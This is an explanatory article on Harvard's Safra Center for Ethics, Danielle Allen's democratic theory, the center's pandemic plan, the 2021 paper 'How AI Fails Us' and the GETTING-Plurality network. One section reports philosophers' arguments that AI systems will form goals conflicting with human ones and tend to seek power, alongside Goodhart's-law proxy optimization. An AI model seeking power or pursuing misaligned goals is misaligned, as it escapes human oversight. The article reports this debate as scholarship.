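# Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics and its work on AI and democracy

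## The ethics center's history and Danielle Allen's theory of democracy

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics is a research and teaching center at Harvard University. Its fellows and faculty work on moral questions in public life and in professions such as medicine, law and business. Derek Bok, then Harvard's president, launched it in 1986 with the political philosopher Dennis Thompson as its first director. Danielle Allen, a political theorist, directed it from 2015 to 2023. Under her, the center began publishing on how democracies should steer artificial intelligence, and in 2023 it launched GETTING-Plurality, a research network that studies how to govern emerging technology and use technology in governing. The network later moved to the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. Allen's work on AI draws on her theory of democracy. It began at the center, which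 had already spent decades bringing philosophers together with doctors, lawyers and officials.

### Thompson and the fellowships

Bok had made the case for such a center in a 1976 article, "Can Ethics Be Taught?", ten years before it opened. He called for "problem-oriented courses in ethics" that would prepare students for the dilemmas of their careers. Hardly anyone could teach these courses because, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *About the Center*, moral philosophers often lacked experience of practical life, while people in medicine, law, business and government had little formal training in ethics. Bok therefore asked Thompson to train people to teach them.

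The new Program in Ethics and the Professions had no fellows at first. In *Notes from the Founding Director*, Thompson recalls that Harvard's schools resisted joint ventures and that deans gave him money one year at a time. By the end of the second year he had four Faculty Fellows, Arthur Applbaum, Ezekiel Emanuel, Robert Massie and Robert Rosen. Fellows met in a year-long weekly seminar, where scholars inclined to theory and teachers from the professional schools learned from one another. John Rawls, the leading American political philosopher of the time, regularly came to the after-dinner sessions. Applbaum stayed on, created a required ethics course at the Kennedy School and built up a graduate fellowship, which opened in 1990 for Harvard students writing dissertations on ethics. An undergraduate fellowship followed in 2013.

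Robert Truog's career is the clearest example of what a fellowship could do. Truog, a physician in pediatric intensive care at Boston Children's Hospital, wanted to study the ethical problems he met in treating critically ill children, but his mentors warned him that it was an academic dead end. In the Safra Center for Ethics' *In Memoriam* for Thompson, who died in 2025, Truog says his place in the 1990 class gave him standing at the hospital and the intellectual skills to help build the field of bioethics. He later established the Center for Bioethics at Harvard Medical School.

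By 2004 more than 180 fellows had passed through the center, and many had started programs of their own at home. The center's histories don't measure whether the students in the resulting courses handled their dilemmas any better.

Technology became part of the center's work early on. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, developed his ideas on internet law as a Faculty Fellow in 1996–97 and returned in 2009 to succeed Thompson.

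### Lessig and institutional corruption

Lessig devoted much of the center's work to a single problem, which he took from Thompson. Newhouse (2014) explains in *Institutional Corruption* that Thompson had wanted to describe a problem the ethics rules of the US Congress did not cover, which is that a legislature can drift from its proper purpose because of general features of how it works, not only because some members misbehave.

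Lessig extended the idea to institutions of every kind. In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig (2013) calls an influence institutional corruption if it is systemic (regular and predictable), strategic (somebody uses it to bring about its effect), and legal or even ethical by current standards, and if it makes the institution less effective. It can do this by diverting the institution from its purpose or by making that purpose harder to achieve. Loss of public trust also counts when an institution, such as a public health agency, needs trust to do its work. Lessig compares such an influence to a magnet held near a compass, which pulls the needle away from north.

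The definition excludes bribery because it is illegal, and laziness because nobody deliberately uses it to influence an institution. The influence is usually money, though Lessig thinks ideology alone could corrupt a court. Corruption in this sense isn't necessarily wrong. *The Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency because its reporting weakened the administration and the public's trust in it, which Lessig regards as fully justified. When some readers asked why anyone should call this corruption, he answered that analysis is separate from moral judgment, and that a tool for finding hidden influence need not distinguish good cases from bad ones.

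Lessig founded the Edmond J. Safra Research Lab in 2009 as a five-year project to apply the idea. He replaced the faculty fellowships with research fellowships tied to the lab. Harvard Magazine's *Investigating "Institutional Corruption"* reported nine research fellows in 2010 and described projects on the financial ties between drug companies and psychiatric treatment boards, on why people praise some whistleblowers and reject others, and on attitudes to risk in finance. None of the projects it listed concerned computing, although the programmer Aaron Swartz was a fellow of the lab in 2010–11.

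The lab closed in 2015 with a hackathon in March and a two-day conference in May. At the conference, Thompson asked Lessig to defend his approach, according to City Ethics' *Larry Lessig Defends Concept of Institutional Corruption*. The lab's clearest legacy is a body of scholarship. In *Institutional Corruption Revisited*, Amit, Koralnik and colleagues (2017) describe a surge of scholarship and credit much of it to Lessig's definition, though Lessig is a co-author.

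### Money, names and oversight

Thompson needed a more lasting source of money than the deans' spare funds. In 2001 the estate of Lester Kissel left the center $12 million, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Center for Ethics Timeline*. In 2004 the foundation of the late banker Edmond J. Safra gave $10 million at the initiative of his widow, Lily Safra, and the center took the name Edmond J. Safra Foundation Center for Ethics in return, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Edmond J. Safra Foundation supports ethics education with gift of $10 million*. Lily Safra gave another $12.3 million in 2010, which endowed the graduate fellowships, paid for Lessig's lab and supported the center generally.

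Thompson writes that the Kissel and Safra gifts together created one of the largest endowments of any Harvard program, and that the donors asked only that the money serve the center's core purposes. That freedom probably helped the center move from professional ethics to corruption and then to democracy within a decade, a shift few endowed centers could have made.

The center took Edmond Safra's name in 2004 and added his wife Lily's later. The Harvard Gazette still used only his name in *Harvard project reframes civics education via statewide pilot* (2020), but was using both by May 2023. The center's timeline includes the 2004 renaming but not the later one.

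There is little information on who oversees the center. It belongs to no single Harvard school, and in 2004 the university's provost, Steven Hyman, oversaw all such interfaculty programs. Bok recruited Thompson himself. The center's timeline lists dates for Lessig, Allen and Eric Beerbohm, who succeeded Allen in 2023, but not who appointed them.

### Allen and the Democratic Knowledge Project

Allen arrived in 2015 with a mandate to combine Thompson's focus on the professional schools with Lessig's focus on the world outside them. The work still included teaching Harvard undergraduates, and in 2017 the Safra foundation gave $375,000 to create and redesign ethics courses for them. Allen also set up interdisciplinary teams that aimed to change policy. One of these teams produced the center's 2020 COVID-19 plan and grew into the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative.

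The longest-running work was in civic education. The Democratic Knowledge Project grew out of research that Allen brought with her to Harvard, including work on the Declaration of Independence. She told the Harvard Gazette that 70 percent of Americans born before the Second World War thought it essential to live in a democracy, compared with less than 30 percent of millennials. She said she wanted to raise the figure above 66 percent again.

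A 2018 Massachusetts law created an opportunity for the project by requiring civics in the eighth grade, when students are about thirteen. The project's staff worked with the Cambridge public schools to write a full-year course, *Civic Engagement in Our Democracy*, which schools can use for free. Students learn largely through projects. The course aims to teach them about government and to develop three habits. In *Phi Delta Kappan*, a magazine for educators, its designers call these habits civic reciprocity, civic self-care and civic self-confidence.

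Experienced civics teachers reviewed nearly 100 sets of materials for the state's education department. Only four, including the project's, met the department's expectations for a core curriculum, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *DKP Curriculum Recognized by the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education*. The reviewers rated the materials but did not test whether students who use them come to value democracy more.

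Several foundations paid for this work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Harvard University, Department of Government* lists a one-year grant of $100,000 in 2017 to bring Allen's research on young people's online civic life into classrooms. Carnegie Corporation of New York also supported the center, which took in more than $3 million from various sources for ethics and civics combined in 2019. The One8 Foundation pays for teacher training and help in schools that adopt the course, with a round of three-year grants starting in the 2026–27 school year.

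### Power-sharing liberalism

The school course is based on the view that people need the power to govern as well as good government, which Allen also defends in her philosophy. Her theory, which she calls power-sharing liberalism, holds that a just society must protect people's right to share in governing as firmly as their private freedoms. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) later applied the theory to AI policy.

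*Justice by Means of Democracy* (Allen, 2023) starts from the distinction between negative and positive liberties. Negative liberties are freedoms from interference, such as free speech, freedom of religion and the right to own property. Positive liberties are freedoms to take part in governing, such as voting, holding office and contributing to public deliberation. The French thinker Benjamin Constant distinguished the two in the early nineteenth century and gave priority to negative liberties. In Allen's reading, most liberals since have done the same.

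She includes Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later work on the subject. Rawls lists political liberty among the basic liberties. But he allows that historical circumstances may justify less of it, while nothing may justify the loss of liberty of conscience, and in the revised edition he describes the private freedoms as the "more central ones". Allen concedes that this is a tiny moment in a vast body of work, but she thinks it is decisive because a theory's fundamental commitments are the ones that hold even in bad times. In the Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023), she said that if political liberty can be given up, a country could count as just while benevolent officials ran it without the people.

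Allen replies first that people without power cannot reliably defend their private rights. She cites W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote that Black Americans needed the ballot "in sheer self-defense". She also argues that self-government is part of autonomy. Everyone lives under laws and customs that others helped to make, so people can fully direct their own lives only if they help make those rules. Neither kind of liberty should therefore take priority over the other in advance. When the two conflict, citizens should first look for an arrangement that protects both, and should weigh one against the other, case by case, only after exhausting that search.

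Political equality in this sense requires more than the right to vote. Allen asks for equal access to the levers of government, ways to redress grievances, and decisions that draw on what ordinary people know as well as on expertise. Allen (2022), in *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism*, gives experts an advisory role and leaves the judgment to elected officials. She also recommends trying new voting rules, such as quadratic voting, which the Colorado legislature has used. Each voter gets a fixed number of points, say 100, and casting *n* votes for one proposal uses *n*² points. Two votes use 4 points and ten use all 100, so a voter who casts many votes for one proposal has less influence over the others.

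Allen's theory then creates what she calls a paradox. People who are free to associate will sort themselves into groups that favor their own members, and some groups end up controlling others. She borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a person is dominated whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no interference occurs. For example, Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, does much as she pleases, but only because her husband allows it. Allen's rule of "difference without domination" is that laws and institutions should leave room for social difference and prevent any group from gaining that kind of control over another. Defenders of racial segregation in the American South appealed to freedom of association, but segregation broke this rule by shutting Black citizens out of power and wealth.

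The US Fair Housing Act shows what the rule might look like in a statute. It forbids landlords to discriminate among tenants but exempts owners who live in a building of four or fewer units, a provision known as "Mrs. Murphy's exception." In Allen's illustration, an Irish American Mrs. Murphy may choose to rent only to other Irish Americans. Her preference produces difference, but at that scale it should not add up to a system that keeps a whole group out of housing. Allen grants that the lawmakers did not have her principle in mind. The principle leaves much to judgment. It does not set the limit at four units, and a town full of small buildings whose owners all share the same preference could exclude people as thoroughly as one large landlord.

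Self-government has economic conditions too. Rawls would permit inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Allen also asks whether an economy leaves citizens able to govern, so a benefit that raised poor people's incomes while making them dependent could pass Rawls's test and fail hers. She wants an "empowering economy", with workers free to change jobs, jobs that pay a middle-class living and leave time for civic life, and economic policy that is accountable to voters. She does not go as far as giving firms to their workers. A reviewer in the magazine Commonweal objects that owners would still make most of the final decisions about production, and that the workplace is where many people could best learn to govern themselves. Davenport (2024), reviewing *Justice by Means of Democracy*, is sympathetic but would like more definite principles for distributing wealth.

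Allen's case depends on a view of what makes human lives go well, which the political theorist Clarissa Hayward (2023) questions in another review of the book. Hayward doubts that everyone flourishes by helping to write the rules. Some people find politics so draining that it gets in the way of their lives, and they do better with art, religion or scholarship. Allen's answer to Rawls partly meets this objection. No state is neutral, so people who stay out of politics still live under decisions that favor somebody's idea of a good life. That is a strong reason to guarantee everyone the power to take part, including people who seldom use it. But it is a much weaker reason to think that a life without politics is incomplete, which Allen needs to show to support her claim that participation is valuable in itself and not only as protection.

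## The pandemic plan and the first paper on AI, 2020 to 2021

In the spring of 2020 Allen turned the center's attention to COVID-19. She assembled a group to plan a way out of lockdown, and members of that group later wrote the center's first paper on AI, which criticized the leading laboratories for trying to build machines that surpass people.

### The Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience

The center published its plan, *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020), on April 20, 2020. It had 22 authors, including economists, lawyers, two of the center's graduate fellows, and Divya Siddarth and Glen Weyl, who both worked at Microsoft. None was an epidemiologist, though epidemiologists advised them. They wanted to replace stay-at-home orders with testing, contact tracing and "supported isolation". Health workers would test people with symptoms or likely exposure, then find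 and test their contacts, even those who felt well. Infected people would isolate with job protection, material help and health care.

The plan needed 5 million tests a day by early June and 20 million by late July. Two weeks earlier, Siddarth and Weyl (2020) had argued for testing on this scale in *Why We Must Test Millions a Day*, when other think tanks suggested that hundreds of thousands of tests a day might be enough. Allen and colleagues put the cost at $50 billion to $300 billion over two years, compared with $100 billion to $350 billion for each month of lockdown. A federal Pandemic Testing Board would organize the supply of tests. States would set the rules for testing programs and make sure counties had staff and supplies, and local and tribal authorities would run the programs.

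The country was far short of these targets. The Rockefeller Foundation (2020), which supported the roadmap, reported an average of 143,000 tests a day in the first two weeks of April. Testing later rose well above that, but Allen said in Harvard Magazine's *Ask a Harvard Professor with Danielle Allen* that the country still needed more tests and had not suppressed the virus.

In *Failing the COVID Test* (2022), Allen and Weyl write that the Trump administration rejected the plan. They had been in contact with Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, but the White House lost interest after April 27, when it and Joe Biden's campaign both released similar testing proposals. In their view, Trump could not adopt an idea that Biden had endorsed. They add that Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, had a structure much like the one they had proposed for testing. The resemblance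 alone does not show that officials borrowed from their proposal.

According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Danielle Allen*, federal legislation and a presidential executive order adopted her policies. The center does not name the legislation, and a bill with a large testing program that the House of Representatives passed in May 2020 stalled in the Senate. The order is easier to identify. On his second day in office, Biden signed *Executive Order 13996* (2021), which created a COVID-19 Pandemic Testing Board. The board's name and its model, the War Production Board of the Second World War, both match the center's proposal, which is good evidence that the proposal influenced the order.

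There is much less evidence that the board changed anything. A year later, ProPublica's *Biden's Pandemic Testing Board Is Hard to Track Down* (2022) found no hearings, press releases or announcements from it, though the health department said the board met regularly. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Executive Order 13996*.

The pandemic work's more lasting result at Harvard was the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative, a partnership of the center, the think tank New America, and Brown University's School of Public Health. Its name echoed an early white paper from the center's pandemic team, *Securing Justice, Health, and Democracy against the COVID-19 Threat* (Allen, Stanczyk and colleagues, 2020). The initiative and the Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published a series of papers on technology and democracy. Joshua Simons,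 who also co-wrote the roadmap, edited the series, and the paper on AI appeared in it in December 2021.

### What the laboratories were trying to build

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) has seven authors. Allen, Siddarth and Weyl had worked together on the roadmap. The others were the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel Prize; Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI; the sociologist James Evans; and Michael Jordan, a leading researcher in machine learning.

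"How AI Fails Us" objects to the AI laboratories' goal but accepts that many of the techniques, such as deep neural networks, are useful. It calls its target "actually existing AI", a term modeled on "actually existing socialism", because it judges AI as companies fund and build it. It bases its definition on how OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory described their missions. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

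Siddarth and colleagues find three commitments in these statements. The first is human competition, or measuring progress by whether machines match and then surpass people. The second is autonomy, the aim of building systems that work without human input or oversight. The third is centralization, in which a small group of engineers controls the money and the decisions. Centralization follows from the other two because, if success means a machine that does well on its own, a laboratory has reason to put as many resources as it can into the machine and to involve few people.

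### Machines that compete with workers

The economic part of the argument relies on work by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo. New technology displaces labor when machines take over people's tasks, and reinstates it when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Computers, for example, displaced typists and created work for programmers.

In the United States the two effects roughly balanced each other from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then sped up while reinstatement slowed, and the workers' share fell. Productivity growth was also much weaker than in the decades after the war, so there was less new wealth to make up for the loss.

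Siddarth and colleagues conclude that human-level performance is close to the worst target a laboratory could choose, because a machine about as good as a person can replace workers while adding little to output. A machine that is much worse than a person replaces nobody, and one that does what people could never do well gives them a new tool. Their example of a better choice is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and medical researchers could use the results. DeepMind is also one of the three laboratories they criticize, so the example shows that the same organization can pursue both kinds of work.

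The historical figures cannot show that AI laboratories caused the decline in workers' share. The paper acknowledges that automation in this period did not rely on today's AI tools. It attributes the decline partly to an older robotics tradition with roots in the AI research of the 1980s, and partly to other causes, including the market power of large firms and weaker regulation. Its claim that AI will have the same effect is a forecast based on evidence from earlier automation.

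### Autonomy, Goodhart's law and alignment

The case against autonomy starts from the claim that intelligence is social. Early humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they knew. The case also rests on the limits of computation, since a full description of one student's preferences among all possible course schedules at a typical university would need more storage than all the world's computers have. A system cannot work out everything people want on its own, so it will usually do better by consulting others.

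A system that works alone must instead optimize for something its designers can measure. This exposes it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A social media company, for example, might want satisfied users but find clicks easier to count. Its software then learns to promote whatever people click on, including posts that make them angry. Siddarth and colleagues say that this kind of optimization contributed to genocide in Myanmar.

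The paper argues that the profit motive, which some critics would blame, is not the only cause, because clicks are a poor guide even to a company's long-term profit. It also blames the habit of reducing complex goals to simple numbers. It recommends limited systems that stay closely tied to the people who use them, because a mistaken target can do less damage in such systems.

This puts the paper at odds with much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper welcomes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about human goals and keep asking about them, and adds that a machine that must keep asking is no longer very autonomous. It values work on AI ethics and safety for exposing the flaws of the laboratories' program, but compares that work to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France,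 which would have left the unjust system in place.

Alignment researchers can reasonably answer that if one laboratory builds only limited systems, another may still build powerful ones, and someone will then need to know how to control them. The paper calls this reasoning defensive but does not explain how to stop the other laboratory. Allen later argued that governments could deal with present harms and extreme risks together.

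Whether alignment can succeed is a separate dispute. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and will tend to seek power, and they find the record of alignment techniques "uninspiring". They were answering a defender of alignment who thinks these objections give little reason to lose confidence in it. If Cappelen and colleagues are right, there is a stronger case for avoiding powerful autonomous systems, but also a greater need for a way to make every laboratory avoid them.

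### The comparison with Soviet planning

Siddarth and colleagues compare the laboratories to Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency. They write that Microsoft, through OpenAI, invested $1 billion in one year in the language model GPT-3, which about 150 people developed. They estimate that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the number of Gosplan employees, was roughly the same per person. The comparison is loose, since Microsoft's money went to OpenAI as a company, not only to GPT-3.

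The paper argues that Soviet planners could not see or act on all the details of an economy, so people lower down made many of the decisions in practice. Where planners did impose their targets, they pursued narrow goals and overlooked local knowledge, sometimes with disastrous results. The paper predicts the same for AI systems that carry the values of a few similar engineers into every field. It rewrites OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit humanity.

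An AI company's customers, however, decide what to use its systems for and can often choose a competitor. That gives the company more information about local needs than Soviet planners at Gosplan had when they set targets for a whole economy.

Allen, Siddarth and Weyl had themselves called for central direction. The roadmap said the country could not build a supply chain for testing in time without "central coordination", and it proposed a federal board on a wartime model. But that board would have had narrow powers and answered to an elected government. Given this comparison, the strongest objection to the laboratories is that the public has no say in what they do, which is also the concern of Allen's power-sharing liberalism.

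### The alternative of digital plurality

The paper calls its alternative "digital plurality", the view that intelligence is social and diverse, so technology should help different people cooperate rather than replace them. It too has three commitments. Complementarity means building technology that adds to what people and institutions can already do. Participation means that people use technology and also help decide what it is for. Mutualism means that many separate projects develop side by side and build on one another.

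This tradition is as old as AI research. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", and he later funded the work that led to the internet. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart, whose research Licklider also supported, publicly demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. Both became part of ordinary computing, though neither imitated a human ability.

Taiwan provides the most ambitious political example. Civic programmers built vTaiwan, an online process in which citizens discuss proposed policies and look for points of agreement. According to Siddarth and colleagues, more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part in vTaiwan or Join, a government platform. This figure does not show how often their contributions changed a decision. Citizens and businesses have also pooled readings from thousands of air-quality sensors, producing a better picture of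 air quality than centralized sensors did.

Wikipedia is the best-known example outside government. The paper cites an estimate that Wikipedia accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches, on a far smaller budget than Google's. Another example is eBird, whose volunteers have recorded more than a billion bird observations. Its companion app uses deep learning to help people identify birds, so digital plurality can include modern AI.

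The recommendations follow the three commitments:

- **Complementarity:** Developers should give up the goal of automating human labor and design systems that support workers. Researchers should study what earlier technologies did to jobs.
- **Participation:** Companies should pay people for the data and labor behind AI. Communities whose data goes into a model should help govern it and share in any profits.
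- **Mutualism:** Organizations should measure how a technology changes the distribution of wealth and power, and report the results as they report on their environmental effects.

The roadmap gave each level of government a job and set dates for its targets. The AI paper seldom says who should carry out a recommendation, at what cost or by when. For example, paying people for their data would require a way to decide how much each contribution is worth, which the paper does not propose.

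The paper also admits that it cannot measure the collective value of these projects. It argues that existing research programs do not try to measure this kind of value, and that each project has evidence of its own. This is a reasonable case for more research. But the paper judges the laboratories by wages and productivity. Without similar figures for the alternative, nobody can tell whether moving money to the alternative would leave people better off.

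### The argument in 2026

General-purpose AI has achieved far more than the paper led readers to expect when it called the laboratories' vision "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

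The paper argued that no single kind of intelligence suits every problem, because a specialized design can do some tasks much better in any limited time. That is still true, but a general system can do most of what people do without being the best at everything. The social nature of intelligence did not prevent developers from building general systems either. Today's general systems are foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and they learn from what millions of people have written. This supports the claim that those people deserve a share of the benefits, but not the claim that autonomy is a mistaken goal for engineers.

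The warning about Goodhart's law has held up better. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, since solutions are only a proxy for understanding.

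The line between helping and replacing workers has also been hard to draw. The 2021 paper praised Copilot, an early coding assistant, as a system that works with people. *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu 2026) cites an experiment in which Copilot made software engineers up to 56 percent faster. Yet Copilot grew out of the same line of models as GPT-3, which the 2021 paper criticized, and newer coding systems can do whole tasks alone. Funders who want only AI that helps workers may therefore also end up funding AI that replaces them.

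Acemoglu still expects modest economic gains from AI. In June 2026 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by about 0.55 percent over ten years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He expects companies to profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term.

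A rough calculation shows why the estimate is so low. Acemoglu puts the cost saving from early generative AI at 14.4 percent across a range of tasks. If that saving applies to 5 percent of tasks, the gain is about 0.7 percent, and smaller savings on difficult tasks would reduce it. But he thinks AI agents have probably increased the savings. If both the savings and the share of tasks doubled, the gain would quadruple to about 2.9 percent.

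Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and doubted it was near. The results in mathematics since then weaken that doubt but do not settle the question, because a computer can check a proof, while much paid work depends on judgment that is harder to test.

The paper's concern about concentration looks well founded. Acemoglu reports that seven companies account for 60 percent of the Nasdaq stock market. He also uses 2023 data from the research group Epoch AI to attribute 57 percent of AI research to industry alone and 12 percent to universities alone. Together these figures show how few organizations have the money and staff to set AI's direction, though neither directly measures who decides it. Four and a half years after helping to write the paper, which tried to offer an alternative to what these companies provide, Acemoglu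 told Lichtenberg that people are taken in by it "because we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative".

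## The research network and its first papers, 2023 to early 2024

The center launched the GETTING-Plurality research network in early 2023. The network moved to the Kennedy School with Allen after she stepped down as the center's director that summer. Its first two papers dealt with private communication and with blockchains. In January 2024, Allen and Weyl published a broader essay on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

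### The network and its partners

GETTING-Plurality is short for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. The last word has the same meaning as in "How AI Fails Us". The center launched the network around March 2023, when the two papers came out. The Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* lists four areas of work:

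- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models
- digital tools for fairer ownership and governance
- technology strategies for US agencies, multinational agencies and global regulators
- "next-generation deliberation", or new ways for citizens to discuss public decisions

Allen led the network. Its other leading members included Weyl, the political scientist Allison Stanger, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, and Shlomit Wagman, who has written on cryptocurrency and money laundering. Its funders have included the philanthropies Omidyar Network and Hewlett Foundation, Microsoft, the accounting firm EY, and the Kennedy School's Ash Center. Neither the launch announcement nor the network's current web page lists the amounts they gave.

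Several of the network's partners were organizations that its own members had started. Weyl founded RadicalxChange, which promotes new voting and property rules, and the Plurality Institute. Siddarth and Saffron Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs experiments in giving the public a say over AI. Agreement among these groups is therefore weak evidence that their ideas have wide support. Some members have since gone to the companies they studied. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* lists the economist Zoë Hitzig, a former member, as a research scientist at OpenAI, and Huang now works at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*

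Microsoft's role raises the hardest question about independence. The company is a major investor in OpenAI and employs Weyl, whose research group, the Plural Technology Collaboratory, is based at Microsoft Research. Even so, Weyl has criticized both OpenAI and Microsoft's investment in it. But his papers with the network mostly recommend new software and public consultation, which a large technology company can accept more easily than a breakup. There is no evidence that Microsoft shaped these recommendations, and Weyl's interest in new voting systems is enough to explain them. The conflict of interest is still a reason to examine the remedies the papers leave out.

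### The center and the network separate

Eric Beerbohm became the center's director in July 2023 and turned it toward civil disagreement and the teaching of ethics. Its key programs are now the Intercollegiate Civil Disagreement Partnership and the Fellows in Values Engagement. The center's timeline lists no AI program among its present work and omits the launch of GETTING-Plurality. Individual fellows may still study AI, but the center no longer appears to have a program for it.

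The network is now part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which Allen directs at the Ash Center. Sarah Hubbard manages the lab's technology work, and Stanger co-directed the network from February 2024 to January 2026. The two papers of March 2023 date from the network's time at the Safra Center and carry the name of the center's Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative. By the time the essay on generative AI appeared, Allen was signing her work as director of the lab.

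### Keeping a conversation in context

*Plural Publics* (Jain, Siddarth and Weyl, 2023) starts from the claim that people need shared context to understand one another. It defines context as background information that is close to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The internet weakens context because people speak to larger audiences with whom they share less, and because their words easily reach readers who interpret them differently. Generative AI makes this worse. For example, scammers have used AI to imitate people in calls to their relatives, working from voice clips those people had posted online.

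Privacy technology and policy usually treat a fact as either private or public. Jain and colleagues want to protect groups that fall in between, whose members share information with one another and can be confident about how the others will understand it. They call such a group a "public". Following Tocqueville and Hannah Arendt, they argue that despots can tolerate private individuals but fear people who organize out of the state's sight.

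Suppose that warehouse workers are planning a union in an ordinary group chat. Any of them can send the manager a screenshot, and nobody can be sure who has read the plan. The paper proposes five kinds of tools, which could help the workers in different ways:

- **Group chats** give them a place where they share a context, if designers fix these two weaknesses.
- **Identity certificates** let each worker prove cryptographically that they belong to the group.
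- **End-to-end encryption** ensures that only the members' devices can read the messages.
- **Deniable and disappearing messages** make it hard to prove later what somebody wrote.
- **Distributed ledgers**, such as blockchains, are records that many computers keep in agreement. They could confirm that everyone has the same information.

Deniable messages do the most to prevent reuse out of context. An ordinary digital signature proves to anyone that Ana wrote a message, while a "designated verifier" signature proves it only to Ben, the recipient. In effect, it shows that either Ana or Ben wrote the message. Ben knows he didn't, so Ana must have, but the manager can't rule out that Ben made it up.

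This protects Ana only if the manager cares about proof. A manager who finds the screenshot believable may fire her anyway. Jain and colleagues expect convincing AI fakes to make people more suspicious of unverified material, which would help her. But the same tools would protect executives who were fixing prices and make it harder for a whistleblower to expose them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could abuse the tools but offer no way to deny them this protection. They also concede that today's ledgers are too slow, costly and public for the purpose, and that agreement among computers does not mean their owners have read anything.

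### Five values for decentralized technology

The other paper, *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* by Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023), covers technologies designed to distribute control of digital services. Its main subject is Web3, a set of services that run on blockchains. Its title also mentions the Fediverse, a network of separately run social media servers, such as Mastodon's, that lets users follow people on other servers.

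The authors wrote soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and they note that more than 46,000 people lost over $1 billion to cryptocurrency scams between January 2021 and March 2022. They still take the technology seriously because it offers new ways to do the work of property registries, notaries and identity offices. Starting from power-sharing liberalism, they set out five democratic values and match each with a goal that Web3 developers already profess.

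| Democratic value | Nearest Web3 goal | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | "Trustlessness", so that users need not rely on anyone's good faith | Fraud and exploitation can continue around a perfectly reliable ledger |
| Individual and community self-determination | Users' control over their data and identity | Poorer people may have to sell their privacy while richer people keep theirs |
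| Egalitarian pluralism, or equal standing for people with different ways of life | Decentralization | The firms through which people reach a blockchain can still hold great power |
| Capacity to connect and coordinate across groups | Coordination without middlemen | Powerful groups can coordinate too, for example to set prices |
| Collective ownership of what shared governance needs | Shared ownership of digital assets | Wealthy owners can keep the returns among themselves |

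To pursue these values under uncertainty, Allen and colleagues borrow the idea of "prudent vigilance" from a 2010 US presidential bioethics commission that was considering synthetic biology. It is a middle course between halting research until somebody proves it safe and allowing it until somebody proves it harmful. Under this approach, developers should state and justify their goals, set up a body to oversee the experiment, publish what worked and what failed, and accept democratic oversight. Allen and colleagues think the possible benefits are large enough to create a duty to experiment.

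The paper is firmest about decentralized autonomous organizations, in which members pool money and make decisions through software on a blockchain. Most give members votes in proportion to the coins they hold, which the paper calls "a recipe for runaway plutocracy". Someone who gains 51 percent of the votes can take the other members' assets. The paper recommends trying alternatives such as reputation scores and tokens that people cannot sell. It also describes quadratic funding as promising, which divides matching funds in a way that gives more weight to projects with many small donors.

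Weyl, one of the paper's authors, helped develop both quadratic funding and the unsellable tokens, so the paper partly argues for his own inventions. It also says developers should abandon a project if their hypotheses prove false, but doesn't specify how much harm would show that they are false.

The paper's main warning is that moderation becomes harder when nobody can oversee the flow of information across all the servers, but it reaches no separate conclusion about the Fediverse. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (2025) partly fills this gap by comparing the technical rules behind several decentralized networks. It finds that these rules distribute control over identity, curation and infrastructure differently, so calling a network "decentralized" reveals little about who holds power in it. In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Thorburn, Siddarth and colleagues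 later proposed a social media platform that would aim to strengthen social ties as well as draw on them.

### Collapse and singularity

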